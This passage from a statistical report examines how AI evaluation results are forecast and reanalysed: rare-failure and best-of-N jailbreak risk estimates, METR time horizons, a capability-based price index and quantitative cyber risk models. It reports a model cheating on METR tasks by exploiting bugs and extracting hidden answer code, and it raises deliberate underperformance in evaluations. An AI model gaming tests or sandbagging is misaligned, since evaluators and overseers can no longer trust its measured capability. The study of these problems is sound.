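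On the real data, however, Kazdan and colleagues combined the beta-binomial with a sampling method that gave each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, while the rival methods used attempts divided evenly across tasks. The comparison therefore mixes the benefit of a better fit with that of better data.

A simulation compared the two-stage fit with the beta-binomial on 64 tasks, with success rates drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The budget was 256 attempts and the target was pass@1,000. When each task got four attempts, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was 17 percentage points for the two-stage fit and 0.4 points for the beta-binomial. Concentrating attempts on the hard tasks reduced these errors to about 5 and 0.2 points. Both methods assume a form of beta distribution, which was correct here, so the large gap comes from how they fit it. Some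 of the two-stage error comes from the choice of bins, which Kazdan and colleagues show can bias the fit even with 100 attempts per task, so we can't attribute all 17 points to treating rates as exact.

The most direct test of a plug-in forecast comes from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They made 100 attempts at each of 159 safety prompts and forecast the share that would have at least one success in 1,000 attempts. The plug-in method put each prompt's observed rate into the pass@k formula. The alternative fitted a beta-binomial to the counts and used its α to extend the observed share:

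share after N attempts = 1 − (1 − share after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

Across 12 combinations of model, testing method and judge, the plug-in forecasts were off by an average of 12.0 percentage points and the beta-binomial forecasts by 1.7. The plug-in forecast was never above the true value. It was exactly right in one combination, where every prompt had already succeeded, and more than 20 points too low in the two worst.

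To get an interval for the forecast, Feng, Liu and colleagues insert the upper and lower limits for α into the same formula. This accounts for uncertainty about α but treats the observed share after n attempts as exact, so it is still partly a plug-in analysis.

An evaluator who models the counts also can't tell an impossible task from a very hard one without enough attempts. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a set of tasks, half with a 30% success rate and half with a rate of zero. The true pass@1,000 was 50%, but the beta-binomial forecast was too high when attempts were divided evenly among the tasks, because a smooth beta distribution gives some of the impossible tasks small positive rates. More attempts at the tasks with no successes corrected the error.

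The forecasts also assume that each attempt is an independent draw with a fixed success rate, which excludes attackers who learn from earlier failures. The data included 10,000 attempts per task, too few to check forecasts that depend on rates below about 1 in 10,000. A developer forecasting over millions of attempts would rely on the shape of the fitted distribution in a range nobody has tested.

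### Many different queries

Jones and colleagues studied the case where users send many different queries instead of repeating a fixed set. Each query has its own probability of producing the unwanted output. In most of their tests, they calculated this probability from the language model's probabilities for a specific output, so they could measure very small values without observing a failure.

They convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that for high scores

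log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

The forecasting method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extends it to a larger number of queries. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores, so typical queries largely determine its forecast for the extreme ones.

The misuse tests used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of an unwanted output among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the straight-line forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten) and the bell-curve forecasts by a factor of about 250 (2.4 powers). The straight-line forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the bell-curve forecasts 72% of the time. When the two methods used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one unwanted output among up to 500,000 queries, the average errors were factors of about 20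 for the straight line and 330 for the bell curve.

The result is encouraging compared with reporting 0% after a test with no failures, but a factor of 20 could easily change a decision about whether to release a model. The choice of error measure also matters. For the highest probability, the average absolute errors were all below 2 percentage points, which seems accurate only because the probabilities were so small. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes scoring rules that work across many orders of magnitude, because underestimates can lead to missed failures and overestimates can cause false alarms.

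Much of the forecast error came from which queries were in the evaluation set. When Jones and colleagues forecast how often queries would exceed a chosen probability, averaging the forecasts from many evaluation sets halved the logarithmic error. An evaluator with only one set can't average forecasts this way, and would need an interval to show how much the forecast might change with another set. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work.

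In a smaller test, they estimated the probabilities by sampling each query 100 or 500 times. They treated these rates as exact, which can overstate the highest one. If 10,000 queries all had a true rate of 1% and the evaluator sampled each 100 times, the highest observed rate would typically be 6% or 7%. Forecasts in this test were more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, but the values used to check them came from the same kind of sampling and could be too high for the same reason.

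Better sampling could reduce the need to extrapolate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly move the sampling budget towards partly written outputs that seem more likely to end in the rare event. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than with direct sampling, on both small and large language models.

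### When the judge's mistakes outnumber the failures

All these forecasts treat the recorded failures as real. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and its judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of sound outputs. In 100,000 outputs, the judge would flag about 9 of the 10 failures and about 100 sound outputs. The misclassification formula therefore gives an observed rate nearly 11 times the true one.

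Repeated attempts make the effect of false positives worse. On a prompt where the model never fails, this judge has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 attempts, so measured pass@1,000 would be at least 63% even for a flawless model. False positives also keep observed failure rates from settling below 0.1%. This distorts the lower end of the distribution, which determines the forecast for large k. The beta-binomial model could predict the judge's future verdicts accurately and still greatly overstate the number of real failures.

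Feng, Liu and colleagues checked their forecasts against the same judge's verdicts on more attempts, so the 1.7-point error doesn't include mistakes by the judge. Their two judges' totals after 1,000 attempts differed by up to 9.6 points for the same model and testing method.

Correcting the count with an estimated false positive rate would take a very large calibration set. An evaluator would need about 3,000 sound outputs with no false positives to rule out a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence, and about 300,000 to rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, which is a tenth of the true failure rate here.

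Having experts check every output that the judge flags takes much less work. In this example, they would read about 109 outputs and confirm 9 failures. If the evaluator knows that the judge catches 90% of failures, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5 to 1.9 per 10,000. Checking a random sample of the unflagged outputs would hardly help to establish that 90%, because only about one in 100,000 is a missed failure. The evaluator would have to test the judge on known failures from elsewhere and assume that it catches new ones equally often.

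## Reanalyses of published capability estimates

In the experiments so far, researchers could check their estimates against an answer key, trusted marks or a larger sample. Researchers can rarely check published estimates of AI capability this way, but other people can still reanalyse the data behind them.

Researchers have reanalyzed METR's time horizons, which track how quickly AI capability is growing, and Zhu did the same for a price index that uses capability to explain what AI services cost. The noisy capability estimate is the outcome in METR's trend, with release date as the predictor, but it is the predictor in Zhu's index, where we expect measurement error to distort the results more. Numbers without a named source are invented or follow from the published figures by simple arithmetic.

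### From attempts to a doubling time

METR has AI agents attempt 228 tasks that would take a skilled person from a second to more than 20 hours. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the tasks as mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can grade. A task's length is the geometric mean of people's completion times, or an estimate if METR has no reliable timings.

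The first stage fits a separate curve to each AI model's results. If t is the length of a task, the formula that METR uses is equivalent to

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the AI model succeeds half the time, and β controls how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes.

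The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The second stage fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the AI models' release dates, and the slope of that line gives the doubling time.

METR calculates intervals with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study by resampling the data. Each repetition draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. When METR introduced its current set of tasks in January 2026, it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. It estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, with an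 interval from 107 to 161.

METR's analysis is only partly a plug-in analysis. It fits the trend line to point estimates, but its bootstrap interval for the doubling time includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks and from chance variation in the outcomes of attempts. The analysis treats the task lengths and pass/fail grades as exact, and assumes that the success curve and the growth trend have the right shape.

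### One model for tasks, ability and growth

Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, replaced the two stages with a joint Bayesian item response model. Models of this kind come from educational testing, where they explain each exam result by the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Moss's version has three parts:

logit(probability of success) = task's discrimination × (AI model's ability − task's difficulty)

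task's difficulty = a + b × log(human time) + a deviation for that task

AI model's ability = growth curve at its release date + a deviation for that AI model

Discrimination measures how sharply a task separates strong AI models from weak ones. The deviation in the second line allows two one-hour tasks to differ in how hard they are for AI. Moss found that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. Uncertainty about each AI model's ability carries over directly to the growth curve.

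If ability grows linearly, so that time horizons grow exponentially, Moss estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). METR's estimate of 131 days is also 4.3 months (interval 3.5 to 5.3). The joint model made very little difference to this number, though the datasets differ slightly because Moss included the later GPT-5.2.

The agreement is unsurprising for three reasons. Release dates are exact, so random errors in the horizons don't flatten the trend. The growth in horizons is also large compared with their uncertainty. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the measured horizon rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes, or about 6.5 doublings, while most of the intervals extend only about one doubling either way. Finally, METR's bootstrap already included the error from the choice of tasks.

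Forecasts are much less secure. Moss tried four growth curves, and their scores for predicting left-out results were nearly equal. Three of them give these dates for a 50% horizon of one working month and of 125 years, a threshold that Moss takes from the AI Futures group's forecasts of a fully automated coder:

| Growth of ability | One month: average date (95% interval) | 125 years: average date (95% interval) |
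|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |

With the fourth curve, which levels off, AI models almost never reach either threshold. Moss also tried a curve in which ability becomes infinite on some future date, and the data hardly changed the prior for that date. A forecaster who chose the straight line and propagated every measurement error would still report an interval for the 125-year threshold that leaves out most of the dates the quadratic curve supports.

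METR reports on its results page that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of AI models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. In a reply to Moss, a METR staff member predicted that the older data would favour exponential or slightly faster growth. When Moss added those data, the curves' scores still differed by at most about 3 points, although a bend in the trend made all the smooth curves fit less well.

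Korenblit, a data science student, fitted two straight lines that meet in early 2024. The second is more than seven times as steep as the first. But a single straight line fitted almost as well, so this is weak evidence that growth sped up.

Forecasts also depend on which period's trend is extrapolated. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030 for AI that can complete one-month software tasks, but a date as early as the start of 2027 if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued. According to a later METR note by one of that paper's main authors, the AI Futures forecast for an automated coder can range from 2028 to 2050 depending on one parameter, which sets how much growth accelerates. Reanalyzing the existing grades can't resolve this uncertainty, because they contain little information about that parameter.

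### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons overstate current capability by roughly a factor of ten, an argument that depends on what an 80% horizon means.

Suppose an AI model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task of average difficulty. That chance might be 97% for an unusually easy one-hour task and 35% for an unusually hard one. If the three kinds are equally common, the model's success rate on a random one-hour task is 71%. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour for a task of average difficulty, but shorter for a random task. At 50%, the effects of easy and hard tasks cancel out, so the two horizons are the same.

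Tasks of similar length can differ widely in how difficult they are for a model. According to METR's results page, GPT-5 had a measured time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Moss believed that METR was calculating horizons for typical tasks, and argued that people who want to use AI care about random tasks. The table gives the 80% horizons in minutes. The figures in the last column come from the METR staff member's reply, which identified the AI model only tentatively.

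| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Newest AI model in Moss's first version (probably Claude Opus 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| METR | about 15 | 42 |
| Moss, typical task | 21 | about 110 |
| Moss, random task | 0.8 | 5 |

The staff member replied that METR's method was already closer to the random-task definition. METR fits its curve to all the attempts, so the part of the curve near one hour reflects both easy and hard one-hour tasks. The method doesn't estimate an average difficulty for each task length, which is needed to calculate a typical-task horizon. Moss accepted that METR wasn't calculating typical-task horizons, but doubted that it was calculating random-task horizons either, since its model doesn't explicitly average over differences in difficulty.

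METR's side seems right about the definition of the time horizon. A regression of success on task length estimates the average success rate at each length, whether or not it models the spread around that average. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the horizon the same way, as the length at which the average success rate over tasks of that length is 50% or 80%. METR's estimate can still be wrong if the fitted curve has the wrong shape.

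It is still unclear why Moss's random-task horizons are so short. Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had also used the random-task definition in another Bayesian model, but his 80% horizons for recent leading AI models were about twice METR's. They were mostly within METR's uncertainty, and his 50% horizons were often somewhat higher than METR's too.

Barry's tentative explanation is that Moss's model treats errors in the task lengths as differences in difficulty. Suppose an expert estimates that a task takes 10 minutes, but most people would need 40. An AI model that often fails at 40-minute tasks will often fail at this one, and Moss's model will treat it as a 10-minute task that is unusually hard for AI. Enough such errors exaggerate the spread in difficulty, which shortens the random-task horizon. Barry recalled a colleague telling him that, for some tasks with both estimated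 and measured times, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured times. He therefore calculated his horizons only from tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

Moss had warned that treating the recorded task lengths as exact could matter, and expected that modeling their errors would narrow the gap between typical and random tasks. This makes the tenfold claim doubtful. But Barry's model isn't a reliable correction either, since his replies gave only plots and a short description. Their estimates also measure slightly different things. Moss's random-task horizon could be more relevant to a manager who can only roughly guess how long each task would take, because those guesses contain errors too.

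Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest another reason why 80% horizons are hard to estimate precisely. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. METR and Moss had assumed that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, but Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to follow a flexible curve. They found that difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rose steadily with human time outside that range.

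When an AI model's success rate falls slowly with task length, a small error in that rate can change the estimated horizon substantially. Suppose the success rate falls from 83% on 5-minute tasks to 78% on 40-minute tasks, in equal steps for each doubling of length. The model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about 17 minutes. If the estimated success rates are all 2 points too high, the horizon comes out at 40 minutes, and if they are 2 points too low, it comes out at about 8. Two estimates of the horizon can therefore differ fivefold when the success rates behind them differ by only 4 percentage points. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing success rates at various task lengths beside the horizons, which would let readers see how large such a disagreement is.

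The flat stretch also means that an AI model whose underlying ability improves steadily will pass quickly through horizons of 2 to 30 minutes, so doublings in that range represent less progress than doublings above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

The choice between definitions mostly shifts the forecast date. Assuming exponential growth, Moss estimates that AI models will reach an 80% horizon of one month in February 2029 for typical tasks and October 2030 for random ones. That 20-month gap is smaller than the gap between the straight-line and quadratic forecasts for the 125-year threshold.

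### Errors in the task lengths

METR examined the task lengths and several other assumptions in March 2026. It estimated that 80% of individual human attempts take within about a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. The lengths of the longest tasks are the least certain, since METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. These lengths are also probably too high on average, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated.

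Noise in the task lengths also flattens the success curve, through the attenuation described earlier. This raises the estimated 50% horizon of strong AI models and lowers that of weak ones. Suppose the middle of the task set is at 30 minutes, and a strong model succeeds on 73% of tasks there. If the logit of its success rate really falls by 0.5 with each doubling of length, its 50% horizon is 2 hours and its 80% horizon is about 18 minutes. If noise reduces the estimated slope to 0.4 without changing the success rate at 30 minutes, the estimated 50% horizon rises to 2.8 hours and the 80% horizon falls to 15 minutes. For a weak model that succeeds on 27% of the 30-minute tasks, the same flattening lowers the 50% horizon from 7.5 minutes to 5.3.

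The noise exaggerates the difference between weak and strong AI models, which makes growth look faster than it is. An exact predictor in the second stage doesn't prevent this, because the first stage has already biased the horizons by amounts that depend on capability.

METR estimated the size of the bias with SIMEX, which adds noise and then extrapolates back to zero noise. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. METR also suggested that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher, again with great uncertainty. The 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5 had little bias.

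After the correction, different success curves gave more similar 50% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6. METR reported the corrected horizons and the percentage changes, which together give approximate uncorrected horizons.

| Success curve | Uncorrected | Corrected for noise in task lengths |
|---|---|---|
| METR's usual logistic curve | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Logistic curve with a maximum success rate of 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
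| Logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours |
| Weibull curve | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours |

The agreement among the four corrections is encouraging, but they all use the same assumptions about the noise. If METR has misjudged the size of the noise, all four are wrong in the same direction. As a cruder check, METR treated every task longer than 8 hours as 8 hours long, which lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%.

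A bias of this size would moderately change the trend. A line through only GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 4.9 months, or 5.3 months if Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is really 30% lower. METR's later note also mentions a colleague's concern that a systematic error in the lengths of long tasks could cause METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

The usual curve can also mislead when AI models fail very easy tasks. METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. The original failures had made the curve shallower, so it fell to 80% sooner and to 50% later. Counting each pass and fail precisely doesn't prevent this error, which comes from fitting two parameters to tasks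 that range from seconds to many hours.

### How much depends on the tasks

METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, and its bootstrap intervals already account for this. Most of the alternative analyses in the March note gave horizons within those intervals. METR had also just corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated some recent 50% horizons. The correction lowered them by up to 20%, which is also small compared with the intervals.

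A few tasks can have a large effect on a capability estimate. When METR excluded the tasks it had made public, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from five machine learning research tasks on which the model did unusually well. Training on the public tasks could have explained the high scores, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate.

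The change to the current task set in January 2026 gives a more direct test. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The two trends used slightly different sets of AI models, and the new doubling time was within the old interval, but the change was still far larger than the one Moss obtained by replacing METR's two stages with a joint model. Having more long tasks also narrowed the intervals. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

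Nobody has observed the true horizon, so researchers can't say which of these analyses gives it, but they can test how well each one predicts results left out of the fit. METR left out whole task families, and the version with the same slope for every AI model predicted those results best. Nguyen and Fithian added their flexible curve for difficulty to that version, which improved its predictions further.

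These are good reasons to prefer the better-scoring curves for describing METR's data. But the same organisation chose the held-out tasks, and their length estimates are just as noisy as the others. An analysis could predict results on them well even if it overestimates how long the tasks take people, or if the tasks are easier for AI than ordinary work. To check for these problems, METR would have to time more people on the long tasks and test AI models on tasks chosen in a different way.

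### Success by cheating

All of these reanalyses use METR's pass and fail grades unchanged. In June 2026, doubts about the grades made a larger difference than any of the statistical choices above. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave details of the expected answer.

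It isn't obvious what grade such an attempt should get. The AI model didn't solve the task as intended, but it might have been able to. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not reported |

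The estimates in the top and bottom rows differ by more than 4.5 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at Moss's rate. The standard method's interval excludes both of the other estimates because the bootstrap resamples attempts with their grades attached. The interval therefore accounts for variation in tasks and attempts, but not for errors in grading.

Suppose an AI model makes six attempts at a long task, cheats on four of them, solves it honestly once and fails honestly once. Its success rate is 17% if METR counts cheating as failure, 83% if it counts cheating as success, and 50% if it excludes those four attempts.

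Each treatment assumes something about what the AI model would have done if it couldn't cheat. Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes it would never have succeeded, which probably understates its ability. Counting them as successes assumes it always would have. Leaving them out assumes it would have done as well as it did on its honest attempts, but an AI model may cheat mainly when it can't find a proper solution. Leaving them out also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

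An analyst could give each such attempt a probability of honest success and use it in estimating the time horizon, but could not work out that probability from the grades. Running the task again with the loophole closed would provide the missing information. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to look for cheating, but any cheating attempt they miss still counts as a success, so even the 11.3-hour estimate could be too high.

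METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement, and it already considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading AI models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. Someone who received only "11.3 hours, 95% interval 5 to 40" couldn't tell that METR had so little confidence in it.

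### Capability as a predictor of price

Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (November 2026 version) measures how quickly the price of a given level of AI capability fell between January 2025 and July 2026. Because AI models usually keep about the same list price after launch, an index that followed each model's own price fell by only 0.07 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 7%. But new models are often more capable than older ones at about the same price.

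To measure this, Zhu fits a regression to the posted prices:

log(price) = constant + β × capability + effect of the month + error

The month effects show how the price would have changed if capability had stayed the same. β, the price gradient, is the difference in log price between AI models on sale in the same month whose capability differs by one unit. Between one month and the next,

change in month effect = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

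Average log prices rose by 0.07 a year, while the average capability of the AI models on sale rose by roughly 1.5 standard deviations over the 18 months, or about 1 a year. The log price of constant capability therefore fell by about 0.93 a year if β is 1 per standard deviation, but by only about 0.43 if β is 0.5. An error that lowers β reduces the estimated fall almost in proportion.

Capability is itself an estimate, which Zhu obtained by fitting an item response model to 4,605 benchmark scores. Ten of the 64 benchmarks serve as anchors, which link the scores of older AI models to those of newer ones. Some AI models have many scores and precise estimates, while others have very few scores. The median standard error is 0.135, and the largest is 3.337.

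Zhu calculated the index with plausible values, with regression calibration and with the point estimates as they are. These are the annual falls in log price, with 95% intervals:

| Treatment of capability | All ten anchor benchmarks | Without six suspect anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
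| Point estimates | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

With all ten anchors, the estimates correspond to prices falling by about 40%, 53% and 59% a year. The intervals overlap, but the one from the plug-in analysis, which uses point estimates, excludes 40%. Someone who saw only that analysis would consider a fall of 40% a year implausibly slow.

The plausible values mainly shifted the estimate. In the first version of Zhu's paper, differences between the draws typically contributed only about 5% of the variance of the index's monthly changes, and most of the rest came from the limited sample of prices. An analyst who checked only whether the draws made the interval much wider could have concluded that measurement error hardly mattered.

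Zhu chose plausible values before seeing the results, but they bias β toward zero because the draws left out the prices. Point estimates don't account for measurement error at all. The regression calibration estimate depends on the choice of group average. It is 0.75 when AI models are grouped by the month they were first priced, 0.79 with a linear trend and 0.63 with a single average for all models. Its intervals are probably also too narrow, because Zhu calibrated the scores once and treated the result as fixed.

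Another reason for caution is that regression calibration made β shallower in Zhu's data. The median β was 1.00 with point estimates, 0.82 with regression calibration and 0.56 with plausible values. Regression calibration assumes that the errors are random and unrelated to true capability and to price. If they were, we'd expect it to make β steeper than point estimates do, as it did in the invented laboratory example.

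One possible explanation is that the errors are related to price. If developers work hardest to raise the benchmark scores of their most expensive AI models, those scores will be too high where prices are high, and the plug-in β will be too steep. Zhu doesn't test this explanation. But the reversal suggests that the assumptions behind the usual correction may be wrong for these data, so the regression calibration estimate shouldn't be trusted just because it is in the middle.

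### The same ranking with a different price trend

The right-hand column of the table shows the results after Zhu removed six of the ten anchors. Zhu had tested whether each benchmark worked the same way for AI models released in different years. The test could assess nine of the anchors, and six of those worked differently across years, even after an adjustment for scores near the maximum. This would happen if newer models had seen the test questions in training, but other differences between models from different years might also explain it.

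Removing the six hardly changed the ranking (the rank correlation between the old and new capability estimates was 0.998), but it slowed the estimated fall in price from 0.89 to 0.38 a year with point estimates and from 0.75 to 0.35 with regression calibration. The intervals for both changes exclude zero. With plausible values, the fall slowed from 0.51 to 0.34, which could easily be due to chance.

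The regression depends on how far apart AI models are in capability, which a ranking doesn't measure. Suppose two AI models on sale in the same month cost $1 and $2 for the same amount of text, and the second is 0.5 units more capable. The price gradient is ln(2)/0.5, or about 1.4. If a revised scale puts them 1 unit apart, the same model is still ahead but the gradient is only 0.7. If average capability rises by the same number of units on both scales, rising capability accounts for half as much of the price fall on the revised one. Zhu found much the same pattern with point estimates, where the median gradient, β, fell from 1.00 to 0.48 per standard deviation while the gain in average capability barely changed.

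A developer could therefore use either scale to tell which AI model is more capable. But the high rank correlation would mislead a forecaster who wants to know what an extra unit of capability is worth, because the two scales would give very different answers.

The choice of anchors also changes how much the treatment of measurement error matters. With all ten anchors, the largest of the three estimates is 1.7 times the smallest. Without the six, it is 1.1 times. This closer agreement doesn't show that the three treatments are right, because they share the same four anchors, and one of those could be faulty too. Comparing AI models released before and after a benchmark appeared would have been a better test for leaked questions, but Zhu couldn't do this for most of the ten anchors because they are older than nearly all the AI models in the data.

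Zhu's broader finding is less sensitive. In all six versions, the central estimate of the price fall is between 4.7 and 12.3 times the fall in an index that follows each AI model's own price. However, the interval for the difference between the two indices excludes zero only with all ten anchors.

An ordinary data problem affected the estimate in a similar way to the choice of treatment. The first version of the paper included August 2026, the only month for which Zhu took prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. In the revised analysis, adding that month raises the plausible-values estimate from 0.51 to 0.73. Most of the listings changed because the source had changed, while the median price change among AI models priced in both months was zero. None of the three treatments could have corrected this, since they deal only with errors in capability.

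Zhu therefore reports all the estimates and doesn't claim to know which is correct. A researcher could compare the treatments by simulating a market with known capabilities and prices, adding errors to the benchmark scores and checking which treatment recovers the right price trend. But the result would depend on the errors the researcher chose. Calibration should do best if the errors are random, but it might not if expensive AI models have inflated scores. Retesting the real AI models on new, unpublished questions would be more informative, because it would show which scores were too high and whether those errors were related to price.

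## Risk models and safety thresholds built on evaluation results

Most AI developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do but don't specify how much harm would follow. Risk models are meant to link capability to harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), mainly at the research organisation SaferAI, explain how to build a risk model that produces estimates such as "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage". They developed the method on cyberattacks. As before, numbers without a named source are either invented or calculated from the published figures.

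### From a benchmark task to annual damage

The method divides one type of attack, such as ransomware against small firms, into four quantities:

annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The team further divides the chance of success into steps, such as getting into the network and running malicious code there. It first estimates every quantity for attackers without AI, using past incidents where it can. It then picks one benchmark for each quantity that AI could change, ranks the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and selects about five of them.

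For each selected task, experts imagine an AI model that can solve that task but nothing harder, where solving a task means succeeding more than nine times in ten. They estimate, for example, how often a criminal group with that model would complete a given step of the attack. They also give the lowest and highest plausible values and their confidence that the true value lies between them. Interpolating between the five answers gives an estimate for any capability level.

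The last stage is a simulation. It fits a distribution to each expert's answers, picks one expert at random and draws a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of events with rules for combining their probabilities, turns the draws into a result. If an attacker needs every step, the network multiplies the probabilities. If any one of several routes is enough, it calculates the chance that at least one succeeds. Repeating this thousands of times gives a distribution of annual damage.

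Using the same expert for every step is a good choice, because an expert who is pessimistic about one step is usually pessimistic about the others. If one expert gives each step of the earlier five-step attack a 30% chance of success and another gives each step 70%, the attack's average success rate is 8.5%, but picking a new expert for each step would give 3.1%.

### The benchmark score's own error

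The simulation therefore propagates each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts, but not any error in the benchmark result. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the evaluations being accurate. If the risk model gives a 90% chance of damage above $1 billion, that figure assumes the AI model's capability level is correct.

An error in that level would affect several quantities at once. Suppose three steps of an attack use the same benchmark, and the experts estimate that each step has a 20% chance of success at capability level 3 and a 30% chance at level 4. The whole attack then has a 0.8% chance of success at level 3 and a 2.7% chance at level 4. If the two levels are equally likely, the average is 1.75%, but if the evaluator records only "level 3", the resulting estimate is 0.8%.

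The level is also easy to get wrong. A model that solves a task 80% of the time doesn't meet the nine-in-ten standard, but it will pass five out of five attempts about a third of the time. If three such tasks are just beyond the model's real level, it has a 70% chance of a perfect score on at least one of them. An evaluator who tests each task five times and sets the model's level at the hardest task with a perfect score will often set it too high.

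Still, ordinary sampling error may matter little compared with the other uncertainties in the model. In the ransomware example, the team estimated a 50% chance that attackers without AI would manage to run their code, with a range from 20% to 90%. A few points of error in a benchmark score would hardly widen a damage estimate that depends on several ranges like this.

Under-elicitation is a more serious problem. An evaluator may fail to bring out everything a model can do, either because they put in too little effort or because the model deliberately underperforms. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would matter more than any other parameter if they included it, because it would lower the estimates in every risk model at once. More attempts with the same poor set-up wouldn't fix it, and neither would an interval calculated from those attempts.

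Two other omissions can also make the method underestimate risk. It doesn't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although Murray and colleagues expect easier attacks to attract more people. Suppose there are equally likely to be 100 attackers with a 2% chance each or 300 attackers with a 6% chance each. The average number of successful attacks is 10, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance gives 8. The method also leaves out how much damage varies between attacks, because the experts' ranges describe only uncertainty about the average. It therefore probably underestimates total risk if a few attacks cause enormous losses.

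Murray and colleagues exclude AI-graded benchmarks because changing the grader would make old scores incomparable with new ones. This also avoids most of the grading errors described in this report. Doing without an AI grader is practical for hacking tasks, where a program can check whether the model found a hidden piece of text, but it would be much harder for a biology benchmark with long written answers.

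The team also tested whether its review process catches bad estimates. It altered three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert and warned the expert that some might be deliberately false. The expert objected to all three, but called one that the team had raised from 50% to 85% "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. The warning probably made the changes easier to spot, and a test with one expert and three altered numbers can't show how accurate the other estimates are.

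### Resampling a judge's mistakes

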